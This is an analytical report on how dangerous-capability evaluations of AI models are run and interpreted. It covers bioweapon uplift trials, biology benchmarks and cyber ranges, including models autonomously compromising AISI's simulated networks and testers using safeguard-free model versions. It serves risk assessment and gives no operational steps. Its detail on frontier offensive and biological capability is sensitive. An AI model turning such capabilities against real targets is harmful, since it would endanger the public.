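Amazon's trial could have missed a modest improvement in biology. Its comparison of newly written plans involved 49 people with AI and 90 without. By a standard approximation, a trial of that size would usually detect a difference of about half a standard deviation (the typical spread between participants). The correction for multiple measures makes it less sensitive than that.

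Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety trials should accept a higher risk of false alarms, because overlooking a dangerous model is the worse mistake. They recommend publishing results with and without the correction for multiple tests, and requiring researchers who claim a model is safe to show that its effect falls within limits set in advance. Amazon counts a domain as showing uplift only if it passes several demanding tests, which is close to the opposite approach. This makes the radiological finding more credible and the negative findings less credible.

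### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic has reported trials on several generations of its Claude models. In a 2025 trial, groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), one group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

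Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as the internet group, a significant difference. Those with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high, which was not significant. Such ratios are unstable. For an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Vaccaro and colleagues list a ratio of 2.1 from the model's own system card and 1.5 from the later trial.

Anthropic also asked people to write a protocol for reconstructing a virus. People using Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on average as people without it. For Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just under the 2 that Anthropic treated as a warning signal. The Opus 4.5 trial had 10 people with the model and 11 without it. If individual scores typically varied by a third of the average, the 95 percent interval around 1.97 would run from about 1.5 to 2.6, so a trial of this size couldn't show whether the true ratio is above or below 2.

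A later version of the trial, for Claude Mythos Preview, used biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or defense. They had 16 hours over three days to write a complete protocol. Anthropic counted critical failures, errors that would each ruin the whole procedure, out of a possible 18.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 (four days) | 10 | 5.6 |
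| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 critical failures notable. Every protocol had at least two. The group using Opus 4.6 did worse than the group using its predecessor, probably because of chance or because the predecessor group had an extra day. As in the study of novices, the model alone did about as well as people using it.

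Anthropic reports that biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a group of six with only the internet, but its written results do not give the internet group's average. A comparison between 12 people and 6 is likely to detect a difference only if the typical AI user outscores about nine in ten people in the other group. A significant difference between such small groups therefore suggests a large effect, although small trials that find an effect tend to exaggerate it.

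In a separate exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to develop plans for a catastrophic biological agent. Graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. The exercise had no comparison group working without AI, so the graders had to guess how much the model had contributed.

Anthropic's system cards from later in 2026 rely more heavily on exercises of this kind. In June, three plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, each working with an expert in using AI, designed ways to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Anthropic reports that two of the three generalist teams beat all three plant disease teams, and takes this as a sign that Claude Mythos 5 made up for the knowledge the generalists lacked.

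That is possible, but six teams are very few. If specialists and generalists were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. This could also happen fairly often if specialists had a real advantage. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Claude Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists came out slightly ahead, though the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

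The exercise does match the wording of Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which concerns whether a model can substitute for scarce experts. But no team worked without AI, so the time saved is only an estimate. Graders estimated that the June strategies, which took the teams 16 hours, would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. In September, seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but people can misjudge what they could have done without help.

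Anthropic also ran a June trial in which five three-person teams used Mythos 5 to plan biological catastrophes. Participants reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. In chemistry, Anthropic found significant uplift compared with non-experts who had only the internet, but it didn't report how large the uplift was.

### Grades instead of outcomes

All these trials of written plans depend on someone's opinion of whether a plan would work. In Amazon's trial, technical and operational specialists judged the same plans. For AI-assisted biological plans, the technical specialists put the average chance of delivering the weapon at 7 percent, and the operational specialists put it at 25 percent. Their estimates for mass casualties were even further apart in relative terms, at 2.6 percent and 19.6 percent.

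Disagreement of this size matters less when researchers compare two groups, because the same graders score both, and a grader who is too generous to one group will usually be too generous to the other. It matters much more when a company judges whether a plan meets a fixed standard. In Anthropic's September tests, two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero on a scale from 0 to 4.

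Hiding from graders who used AI does not fully remove bias either. Zhang and colleagues found that people with AI wrote answers about 38 words longer on average, with more step-by-step lists. A grader might recognize that style or mistake thoroughness for quality. If graders prefer such writing, a trial will overstate uplift.

Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. In the long virology exercise, two of the four models refused most or all requests when tested alone, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero. Anthropic tests versions of Claude that it has trained not to refuse, but found that even these occasionally refused or performed poorly on dangerous biology tasks. It does not think this changed its conclusions.

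Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 percent of the novices using AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. This figure comes mainly from an automated reading of participants' notes, which is not very reliable. The same method detected AI refusals in the notes of 22 percent of the internet group, who were not supposed to use AI.

### What a ratio leaves out

Anthropic's results and many summaries of this research express uplift as a ratio, the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio as the main measure because it is easy to understand and allows comparisons between different tasks. But it doesn't show the starting level. The ratio is five when the success rate rises from 0.1 percent to 0.5 percent, with 995 out of 1,000 people still failing, and also when it rises from 20 percent to 100 percent, with everyone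 succeeding.

If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues propose treating an infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, that sign could easily be misleading. Six people who each have a 30 percent chance of success will all fail about 12 percent of the time, and a single success in the AI group would then make the ratio infinite.

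A ratio of grades can also mislead because twice the marks need not mean twice the chance of success. A protocol with four fatal errors may earn far more marks than one with eight, but both will fail. Anthropic's count of critical failures is therefore more informative than its earlier ratios. Publishing each group's success rate or average score, with an uncertainty interval, would let readers calculate whichever comparison they need. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine evaluations of people using AI for harmful tasks, and data were released for only one, OpenAI's 2024 trial.

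### Who has taken part

Few companies run such trials. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed one for Anthropic and none for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI, although OpenAI and Meta had run trials on earlier models. The existing research covers some kinds of people much better than others.

| Participants | Questions and written plans | Laboratory work |
|---|---|---|
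| Novices, including students | Zhang and colleagues; Gupta and colleagues; OpenAI in 2024 | Active Site; Los Alamos pilot |
| Science graduates without a doctorate | Some of the programmers in the study by Zhang and colleagues | A small share of Active Site's participants |
| Trained biologists | OpenAI in 2024; Anthropic | None published |
| Leading specialists in the subject of the task | Anthropic, with no group working without AI | None published |

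It is odd to neglect science graduates, since Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons is about people like them. Amazon's trial excluded anyone who had completed a degree in the relevant field.

The lack of laboratory trials with experts is a larger gap. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial comparing how trained biologists perform at the bench with and without AI. Anthropic is supporting longer studies of laboratory skill and tacit knowledge, but has not said that they will include experts.

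Experts know what to ask and can recognize a bad answer, so they may be able to use a model's new abilities before novices can. If companies wait until novices succeed, they may recognize the danger too late. Some past attackers also had training. People with graduate degrees worked on the biological program of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

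Anthropic's tests give some support to the idea that experts get more from a model. The company's September system card notes that users who know how to challenge the model catch more of its errors. But several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, and one warned that people may not notice mistakes outside their own field.

Gupta and colleagues argue for leaving experts out because experts can already plan attacks without AI, so including them would mix existing skill with the model's help and inflate the result. That objection is weak for a randomized trial, because both groups would contain experts and comparing the groups would cancel out their existing skill. They also argue, more convincingly, that many safety policies are concerned with whether a model gives dangerous abilities to people who did not have them before, and experts already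 had them.

Novices also far outnumber experts, so even a tiny improvement in their success rate can be important. Suppose, for illustration, that novices make 1,000 attempts for every one by an expert. If AI doubles the expert's chance of success from 20 percent to 40 percent, it adds 0.2 successful attacks. If it raises the novices' chance from 0.1 percent to 0.5 percent, it adds four. A trial would need about 2,900 people in each group to detect the novices' improvement reliably.

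Trials with novices are the right test of OpenAI's High level in biology. However large, they cannot rule out that a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons or OpenAI's Critical level, because those cover help to well-resourced teams and to experts.

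## What do biology benchmarks still tell us?

Because trials with people are slow, companies and outside testers rely mostly on benchmarks. On the best-known biology benchmarks, leading models now score far above human experts. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's newest model scores about 61 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), where experts scored 21.6 percent.

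Results like this leave little doubt that the models know a lot about laboratory biology. The results are much weaker evidence that a model has crossed a capability threshold, because nobody appears to have published a study showing that models with higher scores are more helpful in a laboratory.

### How the main benchmarks work

LAB-Bench, which the nonprofit FutureHouse released in 2024, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions about ordinary research tasks, such as reading figures and working with DNA sequences. FutureHouse built it to measure how useful models are to scientists, not how dangerous they are. For one part, ProtocolQA, FutureHouse added errors to published laboratory procedures, and the model chooses how to fix them.

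OpenAI rewrote ProtocolQA's 108 multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones so that the model can't work backward from the options. It later built TroubleshootingBench to test the same skill on procedures that are not online. Scientists wrote out 52 procedures from their own laboratory work and three questions about each. OpenAI's long-form threat questions deal with misuse more directly. They cover the stages of developing a biological threat, and another AI model marks the answers.

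VCT covers practical problems in virology. Virologists wrote its 322 questions, many of which include an image. Each question comes with several statements, and the model has to select all the correct ones and no others.

| Benchmark | Who set the expert score | Expert score |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | Virologists answering questions in their own specialties | 21.6% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 19 scientists with doctorates and over a year of laboratory experience | 42% (median) |
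| TroubleshootingBench | 12 scientists with doctorates | 36.4% (80th percentile) |

The experts' VCT score looks surprisingly low, partly because VCT gives no credit for a partly correct selection. Suppose each question had five statements, and an expert judged each one correctly 74 percent of the time, independently of the others. The expert would get only 22 percent of the questions right (0.74⁵). A model that judged 91 percent of the statements correctly would get 62 percent of the questions right. These figures are close to the real scores, so the model's lead of about 40 points on VCT could come from a lead of only 17 points in judging single statements.

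Small groups of experts also make the cut-offs uncertain. OpenAI's cut-off for TroubleshootingBench is the 80th percentile of 12 people's scores, which falls between the third-best and fourth-best, so two or three different recruits could move it noticeably. If OpenAI had drawn the 12 at random from all qualified scientists, there would be about a 7 percent chance (0.8¹²) that all of them were below that population's 80th percentile.

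### Why a high score proves less than a low one

When models scored below experts on biology benchmarks, companies could use those scores as evidence that the models had not crossed a misuse threshold. A model that cannot explain why a simple experiment failed is unlikely to guide a novice through a difficult project, though a model that can explain it might still be a poor guide.

Suppose 95 percent of models above a threshold would outscore the experts, but only 10 percent of models below it would. Scoring below the experts would then divide the odds that a model is above the threshold by 18, and outscoring them would multiply those odds by 9.5. If models improved until 90 percent of those below the threshold also outscored the experts, outscoring the experts would raise the odds by only about 6 percent.

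The real tests have moved toward the second situation. SecureBio found that a model it tested in April 2026 exceeded all the expert scores on its question-and-answer benchmarks, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored far above the typical expert on all five that SecureBio used in its latest assessment. Small changes in score also no longer affect the rating much. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on the tests for OpenAI's High level in biology (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), but OpenAI rated both models High.

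The best models still get about 39 percent of VCT wrong, so it is not strictly saturated, but it is becoming less useful for telling them apart. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, or roughly ten questions. The versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested, which share the same underlying model but have different safeguards, scored from about 59 to 62 percent, a range about as large as the difference between the two successive models.

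GPT-6.2 Astra also improved modestly on SecureBio's test about human pathogens, but did worse on its tests of molecular biology and highly specialized knowledge. SecureBio concludes that there was no distinct jump in biological ability. Benchmarks are still useful for this kind of comparison, and a score far below experts' scores is still reassuring for a small or weak model. OpenAI still uses the older tests, and its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October for its life sciences model, includes both ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench.

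### What can make a score misleading

Two scores reported under the same benchmark name may come from different tests. Some model reports in 2025 used a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question, which is easier to guess than a version where the model has to find every correct statement. Open-ended questions largely remove guessing, but the answers have to be marked, often by another AI model.

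Automated marking can also be unreliable. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tested how reliably AI models from three families could judge the content of biology answers. None met the standards Mahato had set in advance when scoring several criteria at once, though judging one criterion at a time improved accuracy. Mahato was studying what safeguards had removed from answers rather than whether the answers were correct. Still, a company that uses an AI grader should show that the grader agrees with experts on that test.

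Errors in the answer key also matter more as models improve. If 10 percent of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a model with perfect knowledge will score about 90 percent. When the best models score 20 percent, such errors hardly affect the comparison. At 61 percent, some of the answers marked wrong could be correct, or could be on questions where good virologists disagree, and the score alone doesn't show how many.

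Leakage into training data, by contrast, pushes scores up. Most of LAB-Bench has been online since 2024, so newer models may have seen the answers. TroubleshootingBench reduces this risk by using unpublished procedures. SecureBio has also made an updated version of VCT that is harder to solve by shortcuts, which are clues that reveal an answer to someone without the relevant knowledge. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 percent on both versions, which is good evidence that shortcuts do not explain its lead over experts. The matching scores are weaker evidence against leakage, because the updated test may reuse material from the original.

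Refusals make the scores even harder to interpret. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its calculations because a model that refuses may still know the answer. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions and gets 55 right. Its corrected score is 61 percent, but it could have scored anywhere from 55 to 65 percent if it had answered all 100. A refusal also doesn't necessarily mean that a question was dangerous. While preparing *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), a review of published research, the data scientist Stephen Turner asked AI models to check its facts, and nearly every model he tried refused at some point.

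Readers can't judge any of these problems without details about the test, which developers have often left out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks three reports from spring 2025 against a list of what developers should disclose. OpenAI's report on its o3 model fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA and 8 of 22 for the long-form threat questions. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23. Without good documentation, outsiders can't tell whether two scores are comparable, though documentation would not make a benchmark valid.

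### Do better scores mean better laboratory work?

Even a flawless benchmark would leave the real-world risk uncertain. Turner's review is mostly about the gap between what biosecurity evaluations measure and an estimate of that risk. Part of the gap exists because answering a question is different from helping someone do an experiment.

Researchers could measure this part directly by running the same laboratory trial with several models with different benchmark scores. If people did better with the higher-scoring models, the benchmark would have *predictive validity*, meaning that its scores predict the outcome people care about. Such a study would be expensive because each model needs its own group of participants, and it would need more than a handful of models. With only five, the correlation between benchmark scores and laboratory results would have to be at least 0.88, where 1 is a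 perfect correlation, to be statistically significant.

No such study appears to exist for biology. The closest is Active Site's trial with novices. The models available to participants included o3, which had scored about 44 percent on VCT, roughly twice the virologists' score, yet most novices with access to AI did not become competent laboratory workers. VCT scores may still be relevant, because the trial could have missed a doubling of the success rate and it tested different skills.

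Laboratory work also requires deciding which experiment to run next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to LAB-Bench, tests this skill using 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics laboratories. The model receives the records that existed at the time and must choose the next step. The researchers score its choice on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria, based on what the laboratory decided.

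GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both met about 41 percent of the criteria. With only 20 tasks, these scores are quite uncertain, and the 95 percent interval for Astra runs from 34 to 48 percent. Reilly and colleagues found that models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that the models had the knowledge they needed but had failed to apply it.

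An experienced scientist could often supply that hint but a novice usually could not, so a knowledge benchmark may be a better guide to how much a model helps experts than to how much it helps novices. The LabBench scores need some caution because the answer key is the laboratory's own decision. Scientists sometimes choose badly, and there is often more than one sensible next experiment, so a model may lose marks for a reasonable choice.

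### Much about knowledge, little about practice

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) points out that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps. Published benchmarks mostly test knowledge and planning, which come near the start of that chain. SecureBio's latest assessment, one of the broadest available, used five knowledge benchmarks and two in which the model carries out a long task by itself. Both long tasks take place on a computer.

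In one test, the model rebuilds a published biological AI tool from the papers that describe it. GPT-6.2 Astra did this well, in some cases exceeding the published results. The other test concerns the safety checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored 69.8 percent, slightly below its predecessor's 72.8 percent. These tests go beyond questions and answers but involve no physical work.

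In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which a model interprets raw experimental data. OpenAI notes that tests using images from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday lab work, because researchers choose those images for publication. BioBasicsBench should therefore be somewhat more realistic, but it still measures how well a model interprets results, not whether anyone can produce them.

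Few or no published tests cover the later, practical stages of a dangerous project. The long-form threat questions cover some of those stages, but they test only written answers. Part of this gap may be permanent, because a realistic test of a late stage could be dangerous to run and would be unsafe to publish. Governments and companies may hold relevant results that outsiders cannot check.

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues could calculate expected harm for cyberattacks, but found the biological evidence too thin to support a numerical estimate. A test that could support one would have to be hard enough to distinguish between the best models, cover a project from beginning to end, and produce scores that independent researchers have shown to predict laboratory results. No published biology benchmark appears to meet all three requirements.

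### The new tests in the GPT-6.2 system card

OpenAI divides its biology tests for GPT-6.2 into tests for the High level, tests for the Critical level, and tests that are only informational. The system card also describes three newer tests that OpenAI calls exploratory. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the descriptions of these three tests.

In **Bio-Probe**, the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, who had run the experiments in 2025 or 2026. Using unpublished results deals well with leakage, and the answers come from real experiments. But the sample is small. A model scored only on whether it leaned the right way would need 15 of 21 correct to do significantly better than a coin toss, and even then its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50 to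 86 percent.

Choosing good research also takes more than predicting results. *Evaluating LLM hypothesis generation in biology is hard* argues that wrong ideas in science often prove useful, and that only an experiment can show what an idea is worth. A model could do well on Bio-Probe by favoring unsurprising hypotheses, or do badly and still suggest something valuable.

In **EUREKA-Bench**, the model develops new computational methods for problems such as predicting how stable a protein is. OpenAI measures how accurately each method predicts results the model has not seen, and grades its novelty separately. The accuracy score is objective, but the novelty grade depends on a judgment about what counts as new. A novel method for a harmless problem is also only indirect evidence of whether the model could do dangerous research, and OpenAI describes the test as a proxy.

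The third test, by Sequitur Research, is a **simulated laboratory**. GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a way to check its initial findings, which would have been several weeks of real work. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance. Of the three tests, this one comes closest to covering a whole project, but its simulated instruments fail only in ways their programmers anticipated. The simulation also assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, so it is more relevant to a capable organization than to a novice at home. OpenAI has not yet set an indicative threshold for the test, so no result can currently count as a pass or a failure.

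OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version of the model without safeguards would come up with new threats. They concluded that it struggled to combine known concepts creatively. This is somewhat reassuring, but the experts were told to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialized knowledge might. OpenAI's Critical level includes help to experts, who would ask much better questions, so the two would have had to use their full expertise to rule out that kind of help.

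Mowshowitz reports slight overall progress on the tests for the Critical level. He doubts that GPT-6.2 Astra has reached that level, but is not confident. That seems fair. The new tests cover abilities that the older ones missed, but one has very few items, one is a proxy, and one has no cut-off.

### When a model directs real experiments

Some recent projects have tested a model's ideas with real materials rather than in simulation. OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a harmless DNA-copying method over several rounds of experiments. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab*, the model introduced a new mechanism. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, GPT-5 directed a robotic laboratory, run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo, to make proteins more cheaply. People mainly prepared supplies and loaded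 and unloaded the machines.

These projects show that a model can contribute to successful laboratory work when skilled people or good robots carry it out. They matter most for thresholds about well-resourced teams, which might have such equipment. They provide little evidence about novices, who would have to do the work by hand. They also aren't benchmarks, because each concerns one task and has no agreed score at which a developer would have to act.

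A third project bears on OpenAI's argument that GPT-6 Astra's low score at predicting the effects of small protein changes may indicate limited ability at design. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which OpenAI published on November 24, 2026, describes proteins that the models designed using reasoning and code. Laboratory tests found evidence that designs attached to five intended targets. Attaching to a target is only one property of a protein, and the result is far from a biological threat. But it suggests that a model can score below the cut-off for prediction and still have some success at design, so OpenAI's prediction test is a less reliable way to rule out the harder skill of design than OpenAI assumed.

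## What do hacking benchmarks and simulated networks measure?

A model cannot do laboratory work by itself, so most biology tests only ask it questions. Hacking takes place entirely on computers, so testers can give a model a target and see whether it breaks in. Cyber tests therefore come much closer than biology tests to what the thresholds describe. Their main weakness in 2026 was that they quickly became too easy for models. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, and OpenAI's newest models solved it the first time AISI used it.

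### Puzzles and past flaws

The simplest tests come from capture-the-flag contests, in which players exploit a planted flaw to find a hidden piece of text. Stanford researchers collected 40 of these puzzles in 2024 to make Cybench. Scoring is easy because the model either finds the text or doesn't. But unlike a real attacker, the model knows that a solution exists. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI moved beyond these puzzles because they are unrealistic, too simple, and a poor guide to how models cope with defenders' monitoring.

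Tests based on real past flaws are more realistic. For CyberGym, researchers at Berkeley gathered about 1,500 flaws that developers had already fixed in open-source software. The model receives a description of a flaw and must show that it can trigger the flaw. ExploitBench requires a working attack. It uses 20 serious flaws in one component of the Chrome browser, according to the security company MindFort. Both tests use known flaws, whereas the first part of OpenAI's Critical level is about new ones.

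GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, up from its predecessor's 78.5 percent, and OpenAI describes the test as saturated. Astra scored 39 percent on a version that OpenAI rebuilt using flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. It scored 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, another difficult hacking test.

Contamination from training data may explain the 61-point drop, or the recent flaws may be harder. If contamination explains most of it, 39 percent is the better guide to how Astra would perform on flaws absent from its training data. Testers could check by running both sets on an older model whose training ended before any of the flaws became public. If that model also did much worse on the newer set, the newer flaws are probably harder.

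David Slater, co-founder of the AI security company Armadin, told Axios that public hacking benchmarks were "totally saturated" by late 2025 (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026). Cybench and CyberGym were public by then, but he gave no score for either. Armadin's agents had extra training and help from human experts, so ordinary models may have reached that point later. Armadin also sells its own AI hacking tests, which gives it a reason to dismiss the public ones.

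In the spring of 2026, models' scores still differed on harder hacking puzzles. On AISI's expert-level set, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent, Claude Mythos Preview 68.6 percent and GPT-5.4 52.4 percent, according to gentic.news. But a puzzle usually tests only one of the many skills needed to attack a company.

### Why a whole attack is harder than its parts

In a cyber range, the model has to join those skills together. Anterola and colleagues represent the chance of completing an attack as a product:

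*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

Each *p* is the chance that one step succeeds if all the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose an attack has 32 equally difficult steps and the model gets one try at each.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99.5% | 85% |

In real attempts, a model can often retry a failed step, so its chance of success is higher than this arithmetic implies. Still, the arithmetic explains why a model can do very well on single tasks but rarely complete an attack, and why a small gain in reliability can then make it succeed most of the time.

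Results from Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, fit this pattern. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94 percent on single tasks in simulated network attacks and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 percent. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed.

### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known early range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model has to steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, that models get partial credit for each milestone, and that each run can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Every run starts with the same access, so the range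 doesn't test how well a model gets into a network in the first place.

No model had completed The Last Ones before April 2026. That month, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps. The step counts were therefore some warning, because Opus 4.6 was already completing half the steps on average in an attack it had never finished.

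GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts, according to gentic.news. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it was also the first model to solve AISI's other range, a simulated industrial control system called Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

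In July, Anterola and colleagues called The Last Ones the best available public proxy for the independent, multi-step hacking that company thresholds describe, but cautioned that it does not directly estimate how often real cybercrime would succeed.

### Zero Energy

AISI built a weak path into its earlier ranges for the model to find. Completing one showed that a model could follow a prepared route, but perhaps not that it could find its own. For Zero Energy, AISI and the security firm SpecterOps built the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and planted no way in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The model had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, and AISI told it only that goal.

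AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the missing run to an unrelated infrastructure fault. AISI saw both models form hypotheses, test them with experiments, and build or repair their own tools, behavior it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

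### What Zero Energy leaves open

The network had automated protection software, but no person or AI responded to alerts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, which would give an attentive defender plenty of time to notice it. Irregular's tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra is relatively weak at avoiding detection. It scored 52 percent on evasion tasks, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 percent, although it improved on the other kinds of single task that Irregular reports. Researchers have begun testing AI defenders in cyber ranges, and early results differ sharply between networks.

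AISI also made a mistake in setting up the network that let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The 12 successes therefore don't show how well GPT-6.2 Astra would have handled that first stage. If it had passed that stage only half the time, its overall success rate would have been about half as high.

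Zorz lists other limits besides the disabled safeguards. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well inside the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and the goal was narrow.

Not all of these differences made the range easier than a real network. Zero Energy followed many recommended security practices and had none of the old, neglected systems that many organizations still run. AISI also thinks a better harness, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could improve the results.

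For these reasons AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling," according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a fair description of what the models can do on this range. They might do worse than 12 out of 12 against a company with active defenders, because the test had no defenders to stop them.

### What it does establish

The results leave little doubt that both models can break into a carefully designed but unattended network without human help, using a route nobody had planned. The setup error does little to weaken this conclusion, because real networks also contain mistakes their owners don't know about, and the models had to find this one.

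The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra is also very unlikely to be luck. If the two models were equally capable and AISI had made only three attempts with GPT-5.6 Sol, the probability that all three failures in the 15 combined runs came from GPT-5.6 Sol would be 1 in 455.

The network's security is harder to judge. AISI considers Zero Energy hardened and, Constantin notes, takes the results as support for OpenAI's Critical rating. But Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." Both findings can be correct, because "hardened" has no agreed meaning and Irregular may have used a stricter definition. OpenAI's Critical threshold depends on the same word, so two testers could agree on everything a model did and still disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

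### Measuring models after the hardest test

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy to last "a lot longer," and the UK's AI minister said nobody had expected a model to solve it until 2027. AISI sees no evidence that progress is about to slow, and believes the two models can probably do more than AISI has shown.

A test that a model always passes can still show how quickly and cheaply the model succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. For this reason, Slater argues that new benchmarks should measure effort and cost. But time and cost can fall without the model becoming more capable, because faster computers would shorten the same attack and a price cut would make it cheaper.

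| Test | What the model has to do | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve contest puzzles | Saturated |
| CyberGym | Trigger known flaws in real software | Probably saturated, judging by Slater's account |
| ExploitBench, original version | Build attacks on known browser flaws | Saturated |
| ExploitBench, recent flaws | The same, with newly disclosed flaws | Not saturated: GPT-6 Astra scored 39% |
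| The Last Ones | Complete an attack on a weakly defended network | Probably saturated for models that can solve Zero Energy |
| Cooling Tower | Attack a simulated industrial control system | Unclear: the best result in May was 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Find its own way through a better-defended network | Saturated for OpenAI's two newest Astra models |

Zero Energy may still be useful for weaker models and for other companies' models, which AISI expects to test. But building it took twice as long as the ten and a half weeks between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. If small gains in reliability can turn constant failure into constant success, a range may distinguish between the best models for only one or two generations.

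Results varied more when the consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 American and Chinese models on a live corporate network. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that only Claude Mythos finished the test, but that the model ranked 15th matched Mythos after Booz Allen gave it a better harness.

### What ten or twelve attempts can show

Each run on a range is long and expensive, so testers usually make only a few. The table below gives exact 95 percent confidence intervals for a model's true success rate, which is how often it would succeed if testers repeated the same test indefinitely. If the true rate were at the lower end of the interval, a result at least as good as the one observed would occur 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were at the upper end, a result at least as bad would be equally rare.

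| Result | Where it comes from | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Example of a model that never succeeds | 0% to 31% |
| 2 of 10 | GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones | 3% to 56% |
| 3 of 10 | Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, April | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, May | 26% to 88% |
| 11 of 11 | GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy | 72% to 100% |
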